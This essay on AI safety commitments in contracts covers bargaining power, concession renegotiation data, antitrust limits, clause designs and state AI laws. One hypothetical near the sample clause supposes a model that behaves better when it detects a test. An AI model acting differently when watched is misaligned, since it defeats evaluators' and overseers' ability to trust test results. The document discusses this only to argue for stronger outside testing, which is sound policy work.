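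A provider with several roles can also put pressure on the developer outside the compute contract. It could honour every clause on computing capacity but threaten to sell fewer of the developer's models, or to stay out of its next funding round, unless the developer relaxed a safety term. Owning shares in the developer only slightly reduces the provider's incentive to do this. If it holds 15 percent of the developer and extracts 10 units of value from it, its shares lose 1.5 and it still gains 8.5. If it also sells a rival model, it may recover the 1.5 as well.

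A developer can improve its fallback by spreading its work across providers or leasing chips directly, and Anthropic is doing both. But new suppliers may take on the same mix of roles. The chipmaker AMD, for instance, committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock.

### A thousand infrastructure concessions

Infrastructure contracts provide better evidence of who gains from revision, because researchers have data on many of them. In a concession, a government lets a private company run a service such as a water system or a toll road for a fixed period, usually 15 to 30 years. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) examines more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean awarded between 1985 and 2000.

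| Sector | Share renegotiated | Average time from award to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 2.2 years |
| All except telecommunications | 41.5% | Not given |
| Electricity | 9.7% | Not given |
| Transport | 54.7% | 3.1 years |
| Water and sanitation | 74.4% | 1.6 years |

The companies asked for 61 percent of the renegotiations, governments asked for 26 percent, and the two sides asked together for the rest. The companies also did better from the results:

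| Subject | Changed in the company's favour | Changed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices to users | 62% | 19% |
| Timing of required investment | 69% | 18% |
| Annual fee to the government | 31% | 17% |
| Assets used to calculate the company's return | 46% | 22% |

Users lost on average, and they had no part in the talks. People who depend on a testing requirement in an AI agreement would be in much the same position as users waiting for new water pipes.

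The differences between sectors fit the bargaining model fairly well. Guasch attributes the low renegotiation rates in telecommunications and energy partly to competition, since a government that could turn to another provider had less to fear from a company threatening to leave. Institutions may have mattered too. Governments and companies renegotiated 17 percent of concessions where a regulator existed and 61 percent where none did. The rate was also 17 percent where the rules were in a law, and 40 percent where they were only in the contract. These are raw comparisons, and other differences between the sectors may explain part of the gap.

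Competition before signing did not prevent renegotiation. Outside telecommunications, 46 percent of concessions awarded by competitive bidding were renegotiated, compared with 8 percent of those negotiated directly. Guasch argues that companies got generous terms in direct negotiations and so had less reason to ask for more. An auction may also select the bidder that is best at renegotiating. A developer could similarly win a government contract by promising strict safeguards, then ask for a delay once it had become hard to replace.

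Later evidence shows that governments also ask to renegotiate. Guasch, Benitez and colleagues (2014), in *Contract Renegotiation of Transport PPP Projects*, put the rate of renegotiation in the region at 68 percent, with renegotiation coming after one year on average. They cite figures showing that governments led 84 percent of the renegotiations in Chile and 64 percent in Peru, sometimes to add projects without going through parliament. But the side that asks to renegotiate doesn't necessarily gain at the other's expense. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2005), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, distinguish government-led renegotiations that benefit both sides from those that only shift gains between them.

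Global Infrastructure Hub's *Summary data analysis* found renegotiation in 48 of 146 projects that secured financing between 2005 and 2015. That is 33 percent, but many projects had been running for only a few years, so the final share will probably be higher.

Most of these concessions were formally closed contracts. *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2002) explains why they were revised, using a model in which enforcement is imperfect. A company has much more reason to ask for easier terms if it doubts that the state will hold it to the original ones.

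### Should the weaker side want closed terms?

The weaker side seems to have good reason to prefer closed terms, since it can expect to lose most revisions, but these terms protect it less when courts are unlikely to enforce them or the stronger side can retaliate. Suppose a developer has a closed limit worth 20 to it, and a government demands its removal. If courts would enforce the limit 90 percent of the time and the government couldn't retaliate, insisting on it would be worth 18. If courts would enforce it only 30 percent of the time, insisting would be worth 6. If courts would enforce it 90 percent of the time but the government could impose an expected loss of 30 elsewhere, insisting would leave the developer 12 worse off, so it would give up the limit once the government objected.

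How a developer's bargaining power will change matters as much as how weak it is now. A small developer that expects the armed forces to depend on it in three years should want a review then. If it signs a closed ten-year permission for any lawful use while it is weak, it will remain bound by those terms after its position improves. A developer with the only adequate model should secure closed limits on use before competitors arrive.

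Terms that favor the weaker side do not always benefit the public, which needs a safeguard to hold regardless of which side wants it. In the Pentagon dispute, the developer wanted the limits, whereas in the concessions, the government had usually required the investment. Closed terms protect the public when the side that wants the safeguard is likely to lose bargaining power.

If the stronger side can retaliate, concern for its reputation may restrain it. Fewer suppliers might deal with a government that punishes them, or they might charge it more. There is little sign that this risk restrained the Pentagon, which announced agreements with eight companies about two months after blacklisting Anthropic. Anthropic's other business protected it better. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company could still list on the stock market in November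 despite the losses it claims. A developer that sold mainly to governments would have had much less other income to rely on.

### Can developers hold the same line?

If every capable developer insisted on the same limit, the government's fallback would get worse. If it fell from 10 to −30, a developer facing the threat that cuts its own fallback to −20 would get 55 instead of 35. The threat would also be less believable, because the government could hardly blacklist all its suppliers.

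One willing rival can undo most of this. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. How much that helped the Pentagon depends on how good it considered xAI's model. If a weaker substitute raised the government's fallback only from −30 to −10, the developer would still get 45. An equally good substitute would bring the developer back to 35 or less.

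The companies still had some chance of agreeing on a common position at that point. Officials were confident that OpenAI and Google would accept the same terms as xAI, but other sources told Axios that this was much less certain, and executives at both companies shared some of Anthropic's concerns. But the first company to sign could expect to take over Anthropic's work, which gave each of them a reason to sign separately, and OpenAI soon did.

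US antitrust law makes it risky for developers to solve this problem by agreeing among themselves. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court applied it to a boycott of a government. Lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the court held that the boycott was automatically illegal.

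Developers that jointly insisted on a safety limit could argue that they weren't seeking more money. A court might then examine the agreement's effects instead of condemning it automatically. But safety would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

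Developers have safer options. Each can adopt a limit on its own, even if it knows that others have done the same, as long as they don't agree on it. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, since the Supreme Court protected joint lobbying in the 1961 *Noerr* case. The Defense Production Act allows the government to approve some joint industry agreements and give the participants an antitrust defence, but in a dispute with the Pentagon, the government would be both the customer and the one deciding whether to approve the agreement.

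Employees can pressure their companies even when the companies have no agreement with each other. In 2018, Google withdrew from an earlier Pentagon project on drone footage after its engineers protested. Employees are probably a less reliable restraint than a contract, because they can't object until they learn what their company has agreed to.

### Whose flexibility?

Evolving commitments depend on a norm of flexibility, and critics of relational contracting object that the weaker side usually has to do the adapting. Macneil was aware of the problem. In his first publication, in 1960, he treated concentrated economic power as a serious threat to freedom of contract, and his ten norms include the "creation and restraint of power". But a norm of restraint gives the weaker side little protection if nobody can make the stronger side follow it. The legal historian Robert Gordon argued in 1985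 that long relationships can produce domination as well as solidarity.

Some of Macaulay's evidence supports the critics. The Wisconsin sellers he studied gave up their legal right to lost profit when a buyer cancelled an order. They may have done this simply because they had less bargaining power, since buyers could often order from somebody else, though it looked like cooperation and may have benefited the sellers over time.

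Carson and Ghosh (2019) argue in *A New Look at Power and Efficiency Theories in Contracting* that high uncertainty leaves contracts between firms incomplete, and that the terms of trade are then likely to favour the more powerful firm. They therefore warn against assuming that an unusual contract must be efficient because both firms accepted it. AI agreements also involve much uncertainty, so the warning probably applies to them.

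American car dealers got around this problem through legislation. They had invested in showrooms and local customers, but their contracts let manufacturers end the relationship with few restrictions, and courts seldom helped them. The dealers organised and persuaded Congress to pass a law in 1956 that let them sue a manufacturer for ending a franchise in bad faith. Courts read the law narrowly, and state laws often protected dealers better. But manufacturers couldn't make dealers give up these legal protections as easily as protections in a contract.

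Defenders of relational contracts can argue that the principles Frydlinger and Hart recommend, including equity and loyalty, restrain the stronger side. The Vancouver Island health authority committed itself to these principles even though it could suspend doctors' hospital privileges. However, it needed the doctors' cooperation to run its hospitals. A cloud provider with other customers waiting, or a government with several approved models, has less need of any one developer's goodwill.

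## Which contract designs combine a firm obligation with room to adapt?

A weak party that agrees to regular revision may get worse terms at each review, but a text that never changes may be useless within a few years. Other industries have used long contracts for decades and found partial solutions. Four questions help compare these solutions: whether the obligation can adapt to new facts, whether the two parties can quietly remove it, who decides disputes, and what happens if someone breaks it.

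| Design | Adapts to new facts? | Can the two parties quietly remove it? | Who decides a dispute? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed core with a revisable schedule | Yes, within the core's limits | Yes | A court, or an expert on technical points | Ordinary remedies |
| One-way rule | Quickly when tightening, slowly when loosening | No, if an outsider must consent | The outsider, on any loosening | The outsider can sue if the contract allows it |
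| Scheduled review | Yes, at each review | Yes | An arbitrator, or nobody | Often nothing, if the parties merely fail to agree |
| Standing dispute board | Yes, case by case | Yes | The board | A fairly quick ruling |
| Payment relief in a safety pause | Only by making a pause cheaper | Yes | Whoever confirms the pause | The developer owes the full payment |
| Publication of amendments | No | Yes, unless a law requires publication | A court | Little, unless unpublished changes are void |

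Only the one-way rule passes the second test without help from a law, so the other designs protect outsiders mainly in combination with it.

### A closed core with a revisable schedule

The parties can put the promise in the body of the contract and the technical details in a schedule that is easier to change. The body might require an outside evaluator to test every model, while the schedule lists the tests. Gas contracts use technical schedules to set quality standards. A sample schedule in *International Gas Contracts* (2022) requires at least 84 percent methane. Gas contracts also often refer measurement disputes to an expert.

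Outsourcing contracts have a similar procedure, called change control, in which one side proposes a change, the other works out its cost, and both sign. The nearest evidence on performance comes from Susarla's *Contractual Flexibility, Rent Seeking, and Renegotiation Design* (2012), which examined 141 contracts for IT services. Contracts that had flexibility provisions or let a party terminate for convenience tended to have amendments that made the deal more valuable without harming either side. But Susarla measured benefits to the two companies, so the results don't show whether flexible terms protect anyone else.

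The main danger is that the parties make the core obligation nearly meaningless by revising the schedule. If they cut the list of tests from 40 to one, the evaluator would still test every model but would learn very little. The core obligation therefore needs its own minimum, such as a set number of weeks of testing.

No known AI compute or government agreement has a safety schedule that both sides revise. Ordinary commercial contracts for AI agents are starting to include related terms. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes duties to give notice of material changes to a model, and trial periods in which a new system runs without affecting live decisions. Some customers also get a "kill switch", a right to suspend the agent at once even if the vendor disagrees. This right does better on the fourth test than a claim for damages because the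 customer can act before the harm grows.

### A one-way rule

Under a one-way rule, either party can tighten a safety term by giving notice, but loosening it requires an outsider's consent. American conservation easements work in a similar way. A landowner gives a charity or public body the right to prevent building on the land, and can't take that right back alone. Easements show that the law can support such a rule, but land changes slowly, so they are weak evidence about how the rule would work for AI.

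No known AI agreement uses a one-way rule. The nonprofit's veto over OpenAI's releases has a similar purpose, but it comes from commitments to two attorneys general rather than from a contract with a customer.

Requiring an outsider's consent to loosen a term may discourage the parties from tightening it in the first place. Suppose an extra test costs 1 a month and the contract has 60 months left. A useless test costs 6 if the parties can drop it after six months, but 60 if the outsider refuses. It would help to make additions temporary, so that a new test expires after six months unless somebody shows that it found something, while the original minimum stays in place.

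A party could also tighten a term for commercial reasons. A cloud provider with its own model might demand longer tests just before a rival's release, so someone neutral needs the power to reject additions that don't serve safety.

### Reviews and what happens when talks fail

Long-term gas contracts have the best-developed price reviews. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The transformation of the global gas industry*, a typical clause covers what triggers a review, how it proceeds, which factors determine the new price, who decides if the parties can't agree, and when the new price takes effect. Inside Energy & Environment (2014) reports that many contracts allow a review only once every three years.

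Gas contracts differ most in what happens when talks fail. European contracts normally send the dispute to arbitrators. Asian contracts traditionally required the parties only to "meet and discuss" the price, though newer ones increasingly add arbitration. Clauses for reopening other terms often include no procedure for failed talks, and *International Gas Contracts* finds that these renegotiations often fail.

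With arbitration available, European gas buyers and sellers kept revising their contracts through very large market changes. Buyers started one wave of reviews after governments opened gas markets to competition in the late 1990s, and another when demand collapsed in the financial crisis. In a third, they replaced oil-linked prices with prices from gas trading hubs. Arbitrators can also keep politics out of a decision. In a dispute between Ukraine's Naftogaz and Russia's Gazprom, the tribunal relied only on the wording of the review clause, according to CMS's *Naftogaz v Gazprom*.

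However, these reviews are expensive and unpopular. Drafters use general wording because they can't predict who will want a review, and the parties later dispute what that wording covers. *Reopening Price Provisions Under Long-Term Gas Supply Agreements* concludes that few buyers or sellers are satisfied, even when they win. In one case, the tribunal imposed a two-part price formula that neither side had requested.

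A safety review would be even harder than a gas price review, because arbitrators can compare a gas price with a market but have no similar benchmark for a testing period. Some gas contracts cap how far arbitrators may move the price, and the parties could adopt a similar limit. For example, a contract might let arbitrators change a testing period by at most two weeks at each review and never reduce it below four weeks.

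The timing would also have to change. One English contract between a port owner and a steelmaker gives the parties six months to renegotiate before an arbitrator takes over, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. Annual reviews, plus one after any serious incident, would fit better. No known AI agreement combines scheduled reviews of a safety term with a binding decision if talks fail.

### Dispute boards in construction

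A dispute board is a small panel, often of three people, that the parties appoint when work begins. It visits the site regularly and rules on disagreements as they arise. In *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*, Glover (2025) traces the idea to the second bore of Colorado's Eisenhower Tunnel in 1975. Claims from the first bore had cost the state about $50 million. The second bore produced four minor claims, the largest for $550,000.

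Later records are also encouraging:

- In a survey of 231 projects, parties complied immediately with 66 percent of 512 decisions. They took 32 to arbitration, where seven were overturned.
- In Florida, projects with boards ran 1.8 percent over schedule on average, compared with 19.1 percent for those without.
- In California, arbitration filings on state transport projects fell from 57 in 1998 to an average of 17 a year between 2013 and 2017, after boards became mandatory on large projects.

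The California boards were fairly balanced, deciding 48 percent of 1,182 issues for the contractor and 37 percent for the state. But their rulings were only recommendations, and the losing side often rejected them. The state accepted 57 percent of the rulings against it, and contractors accepted 44 percent of the rulings against them.

This evidence probably makes the boards look more effective than they are. Florida didn't choose at random which projects got one, and Glover was president of a foundation that promotes them. The largest survey, *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024), relies on reports from 213 respondents, and some may have counted the same board twice. Most said that litigation or arbitration followed in no more than a tenth of cases. However, only 48 percent of companies said they very rarely suspected the chair of bias, compared with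 83 percent of individual practitioners. Many parties also avoid boards. Glover cites a study of 454 projects, which found that companies deleted or changed the board clause more often than any other clause in a leading standard contract.

Cost should matter less in AI, because boards most commonly cost between $100,000 and $300,000 in total, a small fraction of a compute contract worth billions. Finding members would be harder, because few people understand frontier models, have the necessary clearance and are independent of developers. A board's procedure also commonly takes 76 to 90 days, so the contract must specify which version of a term applies in the meantime.

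The expert panel in Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 terms is the closest known example in AI, but it would have ruled only on whether AGI had arrived. A board that serves two parties also has no duty to the public, and the parties can agree to dissolve it.

### Payment relief during a safety pause

Gas buyers on take-or-pay contracts can often stop paying during force majeure, meaning an unexpected outside event such as a war or a government order. Lost demand and lack of money usually don't count. A pause because a developer's model looks dangerous probably wouldn't count either, since the developer chose it. A compute contract would therefore have to define a safety pause separately.

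Many gas contracts also require the buyer to pay for only 70 to 95 percent of the yearly quantity, and some let the buyer lower the quantity itself by up to 10 percent. Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $33 billion a year, so a 10 percent reduction would excuse $3.3 billion, or roughly five weeks of payments. When demand collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic, however, gas buyers and sellers mostly avoided take-or-pay disputes by rescheduling or diverting cargoes.

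Postponing payments would be easier for a cloud provider to accept than cancelling them. If Anthropic postponed two weeks of payments, totalling $1.3 billion, by a year, interest at 5 percent would come to $65 million, which Anthropic could pay. Lenders would still object to long delays. In the gas industry, take-or-pay levels are generally highest for new projects that need a lot of financing, and cloud providers are building new data centres on a huge scale.

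Relief also gives the developer an incentive to declare a pause when business is slow. The contract could require an independent expert to confirm the danger within a few days, limit relief to 30 days a year, and make the developer pay in full if the expert finds no danger. It should also specify whether the provider may rent the idle computers to the developer's rivals. No known AI compute contract includes relief of this kind.

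### Publishing every amendment

Publishing contract terms makes them harder to remove quietly, though it doesn't change what the parties owe each other. It can also lead to better terms, as it did with OpenAI's surveillance wording. Secrecy causes problems in the gas industry, where private rulings give other companies little guidance on how arbitrators will read a clause.

No AI agreement is known to require the parties to publish every amendment. The closest rule is California's, which requires a large developer to publish and justify any material modification to its safety framework within 30 days of making it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. But DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't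 define "material modification", so developers have some room to decide what they must publish.

A contract could make unpublished amendments void. The parties could still agree to ignore that rule, so it works best if an outsider can enforce it. In a classified agreement, the parties could at least publish that a safety term changed and whether the change loosened it.

### A sample clause on evaluator access

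The following clause combines most of these designs. The Evaluator is an outside testing organisation, and the Guardian is a separate charity that represents the people at risk.

A contract can combine a firm testing obligation with room to adapt by making access easier to add than to remove. The Developer must give the Evaluator at least 20 working days to test each new model, with the access listed in Schedule A. Either party may add to Schedule A on 10 days' notice, but any reduction, and any other change to the clause, requires the Guardian's written consent. A standing board of three must decide disputes within 15 working days and may reject an addition that does not serve safety. Until it decides, the stricter version applies. The Developer may not deliver, and the Customer may not use, a model that the Evaluator has not tested under the clause, and the Guardian may enforce this in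 court. If a law forbids any of this access, the board must choose the closest lawful substitute. No change takes effect until the parties publish it, without details that would endanger security.

Suppose that two years after signing, the developer trains a model that can work alone for weeks and behaves better when it detects a test. Schedule A gives the Evaluator access to the finished model but not to the records of its reasoning. The customer adds the records to the schedule on 10 days' notice, and the developer objects that they contain trade secrets. The Evaluator gets access while the board considers the objection. The board might then allow the Evaluator to read the records only at the developer's offices.

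This works only if at least one party wants to know about the danger, because otherwise neither will give notice. Letting the Evaluator propose additions too would solve this problem.

A war begins, and the customer, a US defence agency, wants the newest model in three days and demands that the clause be dropped. The developer agrees to delete it, but the Guardian refuses and offers to accept a five-day test. The deletion has no effect without the Guardian's consent. A US court probably wouldn't order the agency to stop using a model. It could order the developer not to deliver one, though a judge might hesitate to do so during a war.

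The clause gives the developer an honest reason to resist pressure, since the developer can't waive the term alone. But the agency might refuse to sign such a clause. If it did sign, it could still let the contract expire, buy from a competitor or use its powers outside the contract, and it might pressure the Guardian instead of the developer.

If a legislature repeals a testing requirement, the clause still applies because it doesn't depend on that law. If a new law requires 40 days of testing, complying with it also satisfies the clause. If a secrecy rule excludes evaluators without a clearance, the board can appoint cleared testers from a government institute, much as an economic-balance clause replaces a lost benefit with another. But if a law forbids all outside testing, no substitute exists, and paragraph 4 would block every new model. The parties should decide in advance whether the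 developer may deliver new models in that case.

### Should legislation set the minimum instead?

Tillipman argues that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract" for military AI. Private agreements bind only the parties that sign them, and they lack the public debate and durability of statutes. She adds that the government is cutting back its standard procurement rules, which leaves more to each deal. In her view, Congress and the courts should settle questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting.

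A statutory minimum has two big advantages over even a well-drafted contract clause. The parties can't waive it, because a private agreement normally can't override a law made for the public's benefit. California's Civil Code states this rule. A statute also binds competing developers, so a customer can't escape the minimum by changing supplier, and a careful developer doesn't lose business by meeting it.

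Existing laws provide some of this:

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risk and report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand information and impose fines |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No compulsory audit |
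| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The three state laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois's audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The audit comes with rules on the auditor's access and on publishing results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so it resembles the sample clause more closely than anything in the known AI contracts. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. A developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and the maximum rises to $3 million after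 that (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

But these laws mostly regulate procedure. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but doesn't set a minimum level of access for them. A stronger statute could set that minimum and void any contract term that allows less.

Legal minimums also provide less protection in government agreements, where it is needed most. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A state could hardly dictate how the Pentagon uses a model anyway, so only Congress can set a minimum for that use.

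### Statutes also age

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a fixed threshold that will become outdated, as it would in a contract. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that, to address opposition, legislators removed this power and the independent audits that would have started in 2030. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, which the legislature can ignore. The EU's arrangement is more flexible because the Commission can change its threshold of 10^25 operations without passing a new act.

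Legislators can also repeal a law long before a ten-year contract ends. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, after Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

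Congress could override all the state laws at once. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by two members in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of the two, Lori Trahan, has since proposed a federal floor that would leave stricter state laws in place, which is essentially a one-way rule for legislators. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author hadn't yet accepted the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but the full text isn't public.

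The technology industry prefers a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This objection is weaker against the frontier laws because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. At the same event, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a proposal to block state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

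Repeal is at least harder to hide than a contract amendment. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Opponents knew about the ban and could organise against it, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could end their AGI clause by agreement between themselves.

A contract that copies a statutory duty into its own text can also protect people if the statute is repealed. Suppose a customer's contract requires a yearly audit on the terms of the 2026 Illinois act, and Illinois repeals the audit requirement in 2029. The developer would still owe the customer an audit until both agreed to drop it, or for longer if a guardian also had to consent.
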